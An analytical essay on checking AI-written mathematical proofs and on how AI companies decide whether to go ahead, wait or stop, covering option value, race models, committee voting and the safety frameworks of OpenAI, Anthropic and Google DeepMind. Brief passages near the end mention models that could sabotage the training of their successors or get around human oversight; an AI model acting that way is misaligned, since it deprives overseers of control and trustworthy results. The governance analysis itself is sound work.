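OpenAI's release of 6 October is the best evidence so far of how well a company checks results in bulk. The company organised the 722 manuscripts into 372 families, about one for every eleven problems posed. Each family combines a main result with companion arguments, consequences or alternative proofs. The blogger thezvi (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model mostly received a single prompt, which told it to present a full solution even if the problem was "open". That instruction gives the model little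 encouragement to admit failure, so the reliability of the manuscripts depends heavily on the checking done afterwards.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to the Xena post. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) gives about 42% as the share of main results with a formal proof. Neither figure is the share that a computer has fully confirmed. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI never claimed otherwise. The post's author suspects that the company published before it had finished some of the formalisations.

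That leaves about 250 theorems whose Lean code states the main result. As of mid-November, nobody had systematically confirmed that those statements matched the papers, although the post gives no reason to expect mismatches.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code. On the same day, OpenAI revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct statements and clarify assumptions. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, and that a company representative estimated that about half the results were released without full verification.

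Seventeen corrections in 722 manuscripts is about 2.4%, and the three withdrawals amount to less than 1% of the roughly 400 manuscripts without Lean code. thezvi argues that the model's own checking must be good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and few have. The argument has some support, since Xena still reported three withdrawals five weeks later, but it depends on how many manuscripts anyone has read closely. The blog post *Slopocalypse* reports, based on social media posts, that some of the proofs are wrong, but does not identify which ones. The known error rate is therefore a minimum. The sign error also shows that mistakes in related manuscripts are not independent, so one undiscovered error could invalidate a whole family of them.

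Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The company had little to lose by doing so, since it owned a system that could write formal proofs and no user was waiting for most of these theorems. It also could not take back what it published. An audit found fatal errors within a day of publication, so one done beforehand could have found them too.

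### Producing, checking and understanding

Each result in the October release took, on average, about three hours of the computing that OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro service uses. A company can run many such jobs at once, whereas a human referee has to check manuscripts one at a time. If each manuscript took a week to check, the 400 or so without Lean code would take one expert about eight working years, and no single expert knows enough of the subjects involved.

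Even choosing what to read takes time. According to Infobae, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 number theory manuscripts and found that seven were relevant and only one had been checked in Lean. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming to go through even the list of abstracts, which is about 40 pages long.

A reviewer of Lean code no longer has to follow the proof, but still has to read the formal statement and its definitions, look for added assumptions and run the code. Running the code can be a serious obstacle. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to examine its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. The author refused to vouch for the result until the code compiled, which happened only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.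 An outside check that relies on the developer's computer is less independent than it looks. An authorising body (the person or group whose approval is required before the next step) could avoid this by paying for the reviewer's computing.

Understanding a proof takes even longer than checking it. OpenAI's systems found and formalised the Navier–Stokes proof in less than five days. Two weeks after the announcement, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof but had learned very little from its 166 pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis took a day, but *Understanding AI* expects mathematicians to spend months looking for insights in it.

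These different speeds produce a growing number of results that people know to be true but do not understand. AGMAI has proposed rules for such results. A company that waited for full understanding would publish almost nothing, while one that waited only for a computer check could publish hundreds of results before anyone had thought about their uses. Because experts have limited time, it makes sense for them to start with results that engineers might rely on or attackers might use, and to leave theorems with no foreseeable use for later.

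### What a true theorem makes possible

A Lean check establishes that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, but not what anyone can do with the theorem. According to Mint, the physicist Edward Witten called OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof a very important milestone but doubted that it would change how physicists work, since they already trusted the theory. The proof may have almost no practical consequences.

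One of the October results could matter much more. It concerns the multiplication of matrices, or tables of numbers, which is one of the operations that AI training repeats so often. The schoolbook method needs about n³ steps for two tables with n rows and n columns. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists a manuscript that lowers the best known exponent to 9/4, or 2.25, from a previous record of about 2.37. For large tables, the number of steps is then roughly C × n^2.25, where C is a fixed overhead. The new method beats the schoolbook one when

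C × n^2.25 < n³, or equivalently C < n^0.75.

For tables with 10,000 rows, n^0.75 is 1,000. The method could make AI training much cheaper if C were 50, but it would be useless at that size if C were a million. The theorem about the exponent is true in both cases, and a computer check of it would not reveal C. thezvi reports that nobody had found a practical case in which the new method was faster. Somebody had to look for such a case because the proof could not show whether one existed.

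The most useful or dangerous part of a proof may also be a method in the middle of it. An assessor looking for such methods will usually read the paper, because nobody can read millions of lines of Lean. But the paper may describe a different argument from the one the computer checked, as the Navier–Stokes mismatch shows. The assessor may then miss a working method or worry about one that fails.

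A result can be dangerous even if no one has proved it. An attack that recovers a cipher's secret key works whether or not anyone can prove that it always will. Such an attack can still take time to check, and Anthropic's attack on AES, a widely used cipher, took about a month. An authorising body should therefore ask for two separate reports, one on whether the result is correct and one on what it would allow people to do, and should not delay the second until the first is finished.

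### Earlier proofs beyond one person's grasp

In response to worries about AI proofs, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians have long accepted proofs that no single person can absorb. Two well-known cases show how they handled such proofs.

The four-colour theorem guarantees that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that was short enough for anyone in the field to read, but Percy Heawood found the mistake in it only eleven years later. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem with a computer. They showed that any smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. The computer then took more than 1,000 hours to show that none of these arrangements could occur in a smallest counterexample, so no counterexample exists.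 Many mathematicians were uncomfortable because they could not check the cases by hand. Georges Gonthier removed most of the remaining doubt in 2005 with a formal proof in Coq, a system similar to Lean.

The second case is the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetries, and simple groups are the pieces from which all finite groups are built, much as whole numbers are built from primes. The theorem places every finite simple group either in one of several infinite families or among 26 exceptions. About a hundred mathematicians produced the proof over several decades, in hundreds of papers totalling more than 10,000 pages. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but one part had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed in 2004 with more than 1,000 further pages. Other mathematicians kept using the theorem in the meantime.

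Both cases support Nguyen on the question of truth. Kempe's readable proof was wrong, and Appel and Haken's proof was right even though parts of it were unreadable. Mathematicians relied on the classification for two decades despite a gap that a complete Lean check would have exposed. Even before AI, no mathematician could personally verify everything they used, a problem that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". Computer checking reduces the need for that trust.

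The precedents are a weaker guide to proofs that no person understands. Appel and Haken could explain why their list of arrangements was enough and what the computer had to do with each one. No single person had mastered the whole classification, but specialists understood each part, so anyone who wanted to know whether a method from the proof would work elsewhere could ask them. When Alpöge released the Riemann proof, nobody could yet answer such questions about it.

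The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof in Lean of the classification of finite simple groups, built on an AI-written library called Tau Ceti. Understanding the statement alone requires about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to the Xena post, its author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Lean accepts the proof. If a wrong definition had left a simple group off the list, the theorem would be false and no valid proof could exist. But this evidence covers only some mistakes. If the formal statement requires only that every simple group be on the list, the proof would pass even if the list had extra, mistaken entries.

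Mathematicians also had more time to absorb the classification. Its parts appeared over half a century, so mathematicians could learn what each part could be used for before dealing with the next, whereas OpenAI published its 372 families in one day.

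## Rules for choosing between going ahead, waiting and stopping

An institution may know that a result is correct and have a fair idea of its possible effects, but still not know whether to go ahead. The decision depends on how the institution weighs possible gains against possible losses, and on how many people have to agree.

### Expected value and the value of waiting

The usual way to compare risky choices is by expected value. The decision-maker multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose that a company is thinking of giving its mathematics-discovering system a new batch of problems, for internal use only. The work would bring a benefit of 100, in whatever unit also suits the losses. There is a 5% chance that it would also cause an irreversible loss of 1,500, perhaps because an attack on a cipher leaks before anyone can replace the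 cipher. Going ahead now is worth

100 − 0.05 × 1,500 = 100 − 75 = 25

Refusing for good is worth 0, so if these were the only choices, the company should go ahead.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can justify restricting an activity. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model as a choice about a piece of land. The owner can develop it now, which cannot be undone, or preserve it now and decide again later, when the benefits of each option are clearer. An analyst who compares the two options using only the average of the unknown future benefits leaves out the chance to learn, and so makes development look better than it is. Fisher admits to having done this, as did generations of other analysts.

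The company in the example can also wait. Suppose that it can run a test that costs 10, catches 80% of dangers and gives no false alarms. There is a 4% chance (80% of 5%) that the danger is real and the test catches it, in which case the company stops and gains nothing. There is a 1% chance that the danger is real and the test misses it. The company therefore goes ahead 96% of the time, and waiting for the test is worth

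0.96 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,500 − 10 = 96 − 15 − 10 = 71

The difference between 71 and 25 is the option value, which is what the company gains by keeping its choice open until it knows more. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the gain from waiting rather than making the better of the two immediate commitments. The option value doesn't depend on the company disliking risk, since the calculation uses only averages. Fisher shows that the chance to learn can never have a negative value before subtracting the cost of learning, because a decision-maker can always ignore what they learn.

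Waiting only helps if the company learns something. If the test caught no dangers, waiting would be worth 15, which is the 25 from going ahead minus the 10 lost by running the test. With that loss, the test has to catch about one danger in seven to be worth running. A month's pause in which nobody studies the system also catches nothing, and it may lose more than the test does.

For waiting to be the better choice, the loss also has to be hard to undo. If the company could notice the harm early and limit the loss to 150, going ahead now would be worth 92.5 and waiting 84.5. This is why a company can reasonably be quicker to resume a training run than to publish an attack on a cipher.

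An institution could also run a small trial before deciding. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper about businesses adopting AI, compares immediate deployment and waiting with a limited pilot, which costs something but teaches an organisation things about its own situation that waiting would not. The owner of a mathematics-discovering system could pose 40 problems, study the answers, and then decide whether to pose the other 4,000. The paper cautions, however, that a series of decisions keeps an option open only if the possible loss is limited and there is a real decision to make later. A pilot on problems close to cryptography may fail the first condition, because one of the first 40 answers could be dangerous. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run may have failed the second, because nothing published indicates that anyone had to decide partway through whether to continue.

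### When a rival may go ahead anyway

Companies often argue that there is no point in stopping because a competitor will do the same thing. The example can show how good this argument is. Suppose that if the danger is real and the company stops, a rival causes the same loss anyway with probability q. The company stops in 4% of cases, so waiting is now worth

71 − 0.04 × 1,500 × q = 71 − 60q

Going ahead now is still worth 25, assuming the same loss cannot happen twice. Waiting is worth 71 − 60q, so it is better when q is below 46/60, or about 0.77. If the rival has a 50% chance of causing the loss (q = 0.5), waiting is worth 41 and the company should still run the test.

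If the company already knows that the test shows a danger, the argument for going ahead is even weaker. The company then gives up only the benefit of 100 by stopping and may prevent a loss of 1,500, so it should stop unless q is above about 0.93.

It is easy to overestimate q by treating it as the probability that a rival has a similar system or will find the same result. A rival that finds the same attack on a cipher might quietly tell the people who can repair it. The likelihood that attackers will find a result on their own is a separate matter and varies from one result to the next.

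Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much gloomier conclusion about races between developers. The paper concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work that people can. In the simplest version, two developers compete for a prize V that goes entirely to whoever deploys first. Deployment costs I and is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both developers suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are

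Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it doesn't affect which position a developer prefers. Each would rather lead whenever πV is greater than I. Suppose that deployment costs 9, is safe 90% of the time, and would otherwise cause a loss of 900. A developer would rather lead than follow for any prize above 10, but leading has a positive expected value only if the prize is above 110. Tan calls the range between those figures the "suicide region", where developers race although each expects to lose by it. A worse catastrophe only makes this region larger. If the loss doubles, the upper figure rises to 210 and the lower one stays at 10.

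The result assumes that if one developer holds back, the other certainly deploys and is no safer. This corresponds to the case in the waiting example where q is 1, and there too the company should go ahead, because waiting is worth only 11. Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that restraint can be stable when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the disagreement to timing, because Abraham and colleagues consider developers who have not yet begun to race, whereas Tan considers developers who already expect their rival to accelerate.

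The waiting example suggests that both results can hold. Suppose two identical companies face the same choice, each can collect its benefit of 100 whatever the other does, and their tests are independent. If the rival also tests and acts on the result, it misses a real danger 20% of the time, so q is 0.2 and waiting is worth 59. If the rival skips the test, q is 1 and waiting is worth 11. Going ahead at once is worth 25 in both cases, so each company should test if it expects the other to test, and rush if it expects the other to rush. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which rushing would be better whatever the other company did. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes that the label fits the AI race at all. If companies do face the choice in this example, evidence that a rival is testing could change what they do, while further warnings about the size of the catastrophe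 might not.

The assumption that both can collect the benefit matters a great deal. Most of a theorem's practical value does not depend on who proves it, but the credit goes to whoever proves it first. A company that counts prestige as a large part of its benefit therefore moves closer to Tan's winner-takes-all race. The same may be true of a company in a large market. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and find that above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

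A company may also believe that it should deploy first because it is more careful than its rivals. Tan calls this incentive the "saviour premium" and calculates it by multiplying the harm from a catastrophe (D) by the difference between the two developers' chances of deploying safely. If D is 900 and the difference is five percentage points, the premium is 45, which exceeds the deployment cost of 9. The developer would then deploy first even if the prize were worthless. Tan finds this reasoning in past statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. They cannot all be the most careful, so an authorising body should ask for evidence of the difference in safety before giving the argument any weight.

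### What the sums leave out

Nobody knows the probability of a loss to within a percentage point, and for many mathematical discoveries nobody knows it to within a factor of ten. But the choice often does not depend on the exact figure. In the first example, with no rival and the other numbers unchanged, the company should go ahead at once if the probability of a loss is below about 0.9%, run the test first if it is between about 0.9% and 24%, and refuse outright if it is higher. Two assessors who put the probability at 2% and 20% should therefore both decide to run the test. An institution can learn more from working out such a range than from arguing about whether the right figure is 4% or 6%.

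The test does not have to be very accurate either. If it also raised false alarms, the company would lose the benefit of some safe projects, but waiting would still be better than going ahead unless the test wrongly stopped almost half of all safe projects.

It matters more whose gains and losses the company counts. Suppose the loss is 1,500, but the company bears only 150 of it and the public bears the rest. For the company, going ahead now is worth 92.5 and waiting is worth 84.5, so it skips a test that would be well worth running for society as a whole. Even a careful company that judges the danger correctly would make this choice if it left other people's losses out of the calculation.

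The company may leave out other people's benefits too, such as those that patients, engineers or defenders of computer networks lose while a useful result waits for a test. In the example, waiting remains the better choice unless their loss from the delay exceeds 46. Delay can also do irreversible harm. The OECD notes that delaying climate policy avoids irreversible spending but allows warming that may be irreversible. A company that puts off looking for a weakness in a cipher can also allow harm that nobody can undo.

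The example covers one decision, but the owner of such a system makes many. Each project that goes through the test still has a 1% chance of ending in the loss. After 50 similar and independent projects, the chance of at least one loss is about 40%. If the company can absorb a loss and carry on, it can add up the expected values and accept that risk. If a loss would destroy the company, or something that society cannot rebuild, it also wipes out the benefits of all the later projects, so the expected value calculated for a single project understates the risk.

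### How many people must agree

The rules so far are for a single decision-maker, but often several people or companies could each go ahead alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that in such cases somebody goes ahead too often, even if everybody wants only the common good.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat. In 1939 he noticed that splitting uranium releases more neutrons than it takes to start the process, which made a chain reaction and an enormous explosion possible. He decided to tell nobody, and other physicists who saw the same thing may have done likewise. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because Germany was probably working on a bomb, which set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that the German threat had been smaller than it seemed.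 Bostrom and colleagues do not claim to know whether telling was a mistake, but because many people held the secret separately, it lasted only until one of them changed their mind.

In their model, each person estimates the value of an action, and each estimate equals the true value plus a random error. Suppose that the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that the action would do good. If N people can each act alone, the chance that at least one of them does is

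1 − (1 − 0.16)^N

The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50% with four people and 58% with five. The average of their estimates would probably have been right, but the highest estimate decides what happens, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. Likewise, if five AI companies can each aim a system at the same cipher and each decides for itself, the most optimistic company decides for everyone who uses the cipher.

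People who know about the unilateralist's curse can correct for it by raising their own standard for acting. Before acting, they should ask what the action is likely to be worth if everyone else who could have taken it has decided against it. In one version of the model, the only person able to act should go ahead whenever their estimate of the action's value is above zero, but each of two people should require at least 0.54, and each of four at least 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* therefore objects to treating the curse as a flaw in collective action as such, because it affects people who take their own estimates at face value. That is right in principle, but the correction requires some idea of how many others could act, which AI companies may not know because they keep their strongest models secret from each other.

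A group can also agree on who decides. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because the most optimistic person would no longer always get their way. But the group would still depend on one person's judgement. A majority vote does better, and in their model it comes close to the result that perfect knowledge would give.

The main objection is historical. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises that Bostrom and colleagues concede the point about history. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures, and that when most people were too deferential, a bias towards acting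 alone may have helped correct for that. This reply seems to me too convenient as a reading of history, but it identifies what to look for in the present case.

 AI companies compete to be first with a result, so they hardly suffer from an excess of deference that lone action could correct.

A group has the opposite problem when any one member can block an action. The member with the most pessimistic estimate then decides, so the group refuses too often. For example, any permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution.

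Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, give a way to compare the rules in between. In a polyarchy, a project goes ahead as soon as any one unit accepts it. In a hierarchy, each level passes a project up only if it approves, so every level has to agree. In a committee, all n members judge the project, and it goes ahead if at least k of them approve. If each member independently approves with probability p, the chance that the committee approves is

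P = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), added up from j = k to j = n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n.

Suppose nine reviewers each make the wrong judgement 20% of the time, so each approves a harmful project with probability 0.2 and a good one with probability 0.8. If approval from any one reviewer is enough, a harmful project is stopped only if all nine reject it, so it passes with probability 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87%. The results for the other rules are as follows.

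| Approvals needed | Harmful project passes | Good project blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 87% | about 1 in 2 million |
| 5 of 9 (majority) | 2% | 2% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.3% | 9% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 9 of 9 (unanimity) | about 1 in 2 million | 87% |

A majority vote approves far fewer harmful projects and blocks far fewer good ones than a single reviewer does. Requiring unanimity almost never lets a harmful project through, but it also blocks most of the good ones.

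The best rule depends on the stakes. Sah and Stiglitz show that a committee should require more agreement when more of the projects before it are bad or when the bad ones do more damage. For the project with a 5% chance of losing 1,500, a simple majority of these nine reviewers gives the highest expected value, about 92 before subtracting the cost of the review. Requiring six approvals becomes better if the possible loss is above about 7,700, and requiring seven becomes better if it is above about 122,000. Unanimity is best only if the loss is more than 300,000 times the benefit. Some catastrophes might be that bad, but most mathematical results could not cause one.

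The order in which people review a project also affects how many reviews it needs. A committee of nine always needs nine, while a hierarchy of nine rejects a harmful project after an average of 1.25, because the first reviewer usually stops it. But a good project has to pass each level in turn, and Sah and Stiglitz note that this makes a hierarchy the slowest of the three, which matters when delay is harmful.

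An institution can also let a single reviewer delay a project but not cancel it. Suppose any one of the nine reviewers could insist on the test that costs 10. At least one would demand it for 87% of safe projects, and these unnecessary tests would cost about 8 on average. If any one of them could permanently refuse a project, the lost benefits would average about 82. It is therefore reasonable to let one worried reviewer pause a project, but to require wider agreement before cancelling it or taking an irreversible step.

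### Reviewers who make the same mistake

These figures hold only if the reviewers err independently. Suppose each reviewer still errs 20% of the time, but half of those errors have a common cause. There is then a 10% chance that a shared cause, such as a misleading summary of the test results, leads all nine to the wrong answer. Otherwise they err separately, about 11% of the time. A majority then approves a harmful project about 10% of the time instead of 2%. Requiring unanimity does no better, since the chance that all nine wrongly approve rises from one in two million to one in ten. Adding more reviewers who read the same summary would not lower it.

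Reviewers of mathematics are especially likely to miss the same things. Few people can follow a given proof, and those who can often trained together and know the same methods. If the proof is a thousand pages long, they may all ask the same AI model to explain it. If its explanation omits a dangerous method, nine reviewers may provide little more protection than one.

Shared incentives can do even more damage. Suppose that all nine reviewers own shares in the company, and that this makes each of them approve a harmful project 40% of the time. A majority then approves it 27% of the time. If each reviewer instead approves it 60% of the time, a majority approves it 73% of the time, so the committee does worse than any one member would alone. This follows from Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. If members' errors are independent, the majority in a large group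 will probably be right when each member is right more than half the time, and probably wrong when each is wrong more than half the time. Bostrom and colleagues therefore claim that a majority vote reduces bias only where the members' biases are at least partly independent.

Reviewers should still share their evidence. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, a group does best if it pools everything its members know. Sah and Stiglitz assume that each member reports only a yes or a no, which leaves out most of what that member has learned. This loss can be serious in mathematics. If eight reviewers see no danger and the ninth produces a working attack, the ninth is right despite being outvoted, and the others can confirm this by running the attack.

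The danger comes from reviewers sharing conclusions before everyone has formed their own. They can reduce it by writing down their judgements separately, then exchanging evidence, then voting. It also helps if they use different AI models and tests, and if some reviewers have nothing to gain from approval. These steps don't guarantee that the judgements are independent, so an institution should not treat nine signatures as proof that the risk is one in two million.

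### Precaution or expected value

Reviewers who agree on all the facts may still disagree about how much risk to accept. A reviewer who follows an expected-value rule chooses the option with the best average outcome, while one who follows a precautionary rule gives special weight to avoiding the worst outcomes and may refuse a project that is worthwhile on average.

The case for expected value is strongest where delay also costs lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies it to AI far more capable than people in almost every field, and compares building such AI with risky surgery for a fatal disease. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that success would cure ageing and raise this to 1,400. If x is the chance that the attempt kills everyone, going ahead increases life expectancy when

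(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The figure is very sensitive to the size of the benefit. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then includes the option of waiting while researchers make the technology safer. Long delays are worthwhile only if safety improves at a moderate or fairly slow rate. If it improves quickly, a short wait is enough. If it barely improves, people die during the wait for little gain in safety, although refusing to deploy at all can be best when the initial risk is extremely high. For many settings of the model, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, though Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Few theorems would bring benefits on this scale, so the 97% figure is not a guide for mathematics, but the method is still useful because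 it requires decision-makers to count what people lose by waiting.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations and what people want. Haggstrom argues that most people would not accept anything near these odds in exchange for a very long life, and that nobody has asked them. At the least, Haggstrom would want the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The lack of consent is the most serious objection to expected-value rules in general, and more accurate probabilities would not answer it, because these rules allow a large enough gain to some people to outweigh a disaster for others who never agreed to the risk.

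Precaution makes most sense when the worst outcome is irreversible and nobody can reliably quantify it. Tan cites work by the economists Martin Weitzman, Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich as showing that strong precaution is justified under deep uncertainty about catastrophes, because the ordinary calculations fail. A fixed limit is also harder to argue away in practice, since a company that wants to go ahead can usually justify doing so with defensible numbers.

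Refusing can also lead to disaster. Suppose the company in the waiting example follows the strictest precautionary rule and picks the choice whose worst outcome is least bad. Without a rival, the worst outcome of going ahead is −1,400 (the loss of 1,500 less the benefit of 100), and the worst outcome of refusing is 0, so the company refuses. Now suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a rival would cause the loss anyway. The worst outcome of refusing becomes −1,500, which is worse than −1,400, so under the same rule the company goes ahead. Because the rule ignores probabilities, a remote possibility can reverse the decision, and anyone could block a project, or force one through, by describing a bad enough scenario.

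A limit on the probability of irreversible harm avoids the worst of this. Suppose the company will not approve any project with more than a 2% chance of such harm. It could not go ahead at once, because the chance is 5%. If it ran the test and found nothing, the chance would fall to about 1%, and it could proceed. Maximising expected value leads to the same course, but under the limit the company could not skip the test, however large the promised benefit. The company still has to estimate the probability, and if both acting and refusing could exceed the limit, it has to compare the two risks.

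Somebody also has to choose the limit, and a company could get around it by dividing one dangerous programme into many small projects. The company would therefore also need a limit on its total risk. If that limit were 5% a year, it could approve five projects that each carry a 1% risk, but not a sixth.

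## Who approves and who can stop inside the company

A limit on risk works only if somebody has the job of applying it. The companies that own the strongest systems have mostly given that job to their own executives. Their safety frameworks set out who advises those executives and who may overrule them.

### How a decision moves through OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of AI ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, for a model that significantly increases an existing danger, and a Critical threshold, for a model that could create a new one. The framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

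OpenAI employees test each new model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, and can first ask for more evidence, such as results from experts trying to misuse the model. If the model has crossed a threshold, employees write a second report on how it could cause harm, what protections they plan, how well those protections work and how much risk remains. The group then recommends going ahead, testing further or strengthening the protections. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the decision.

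The framework lets management decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster". Management also appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who has the final word within the group. This arrangement lets the company act quickly and makes it clear who is responsible. But the advisers depend on management for reappointment, and the chief executive could approve a release that all of them opposed.

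The Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive. It is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. However, the framework does not require the committee to see a decision before it takes effect. If people had already read a theorem by then, reversing the decision would be too late.

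The standard for approval is also loose. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the framework gives no figure for acceptable risk. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards do not state a level of assurance.

The framework deals with models. It does not cover choosing a problem or publishing a theorem, because neither is a deployment, though the owner of a mathematics-discovering system has to make both decisions. It did not require the Safety Advisory Group to look at the 722 manuscripts before OpenAI published them. OpenAI's chief research officer gave the instruction to restrict the company's work on cryptography.

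OpenAI could add mathematics to the abilities it tracks, but it would have trouble meeting its own conditions for doing so. The danger must be plausible, severe and new, and the damage must be immediate or irreparable. A break in a common cipher might meet these conditions. But the danger must also be measurable, which means that tests can show how close a model is to causing it. Tests can measure how good a model is at mathematics, but they can't show how close it is to a theorem that nobody has imagined.

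### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, relies more on written argument. The company publishes Risk Reports that describe what its models can do, how they might cause harm and what protections it has in place. It also explains in them whether it thinks the benefits of training and deploying the models justify the risks. Under the 2025 version of the policy, the chief executive and a senior manager called the Responsible Scaling Officer made the main decisions together and then informed the board.

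Anthropic also has a body outside management, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. When Anthropic created the trust, it gave the trustees the power to choose a growing share of the company's directors, and eventually a majority. In April 2026, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes, the trustees also gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, and the right to regular briefings. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, adds that the board and the trust must both approve a decision to go ahead if it rests partly on marginal risk. Requiring their consent here is sensible, because a company can easily excuse a danger by pointing to a competitor that creates the same one. In other cases, the trustees can influence who oversees the chief executive and what evidence they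 receive, but cannot stop a particular model.

Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, which makes the trust's independence more important because new shareholders will usually want growth. The trust's powers depend partly on who holds the voting shares, since Anthropic's original arrangements allow a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent.

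Anthropic's policy also separates the company's own commitments from a stricter list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will not commit to following the stricter list alone, but it has promised to follow parts of the list if it can be confident that competitors are doing the same. Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. The company now argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It accepts that this situation has not yet arisen. The earlier calculations about rivals showed that this argument is strong only when a rival is almost certain to cause the same harm, so Anthropic would have to demonstrate that near-certainty each time it relied on the argument.

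OpenAI's framework has a narrower exception. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework named three internal councils that might approve the plan for a model that reached a warning threshold. It listed them as alternatives, so outsiders could not tell which would make the final decision. In September 2025, the company said it would review a safety case before releasing a model that had reached one of its critical capability levels.

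### Whether internal use counts

All three companies' policies cover some internal use. Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews in 2025 to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. Anthropic's policy covers models that could sabotage the company's own work, for example by interfering with the training of their successors, a danger Anthropic considers likely to arise first inside AI companies. If a model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI requires protection against misbehavior by the model before large-scale internal use. It also requires safeguards during development if a model reaches any Critical threshold.

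OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, still leaves gaps. It covers released models, but covers internal ones only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, goes further. It divides a model's life into research, internal use and release, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may take part in these reviews, but the post does not require it to.

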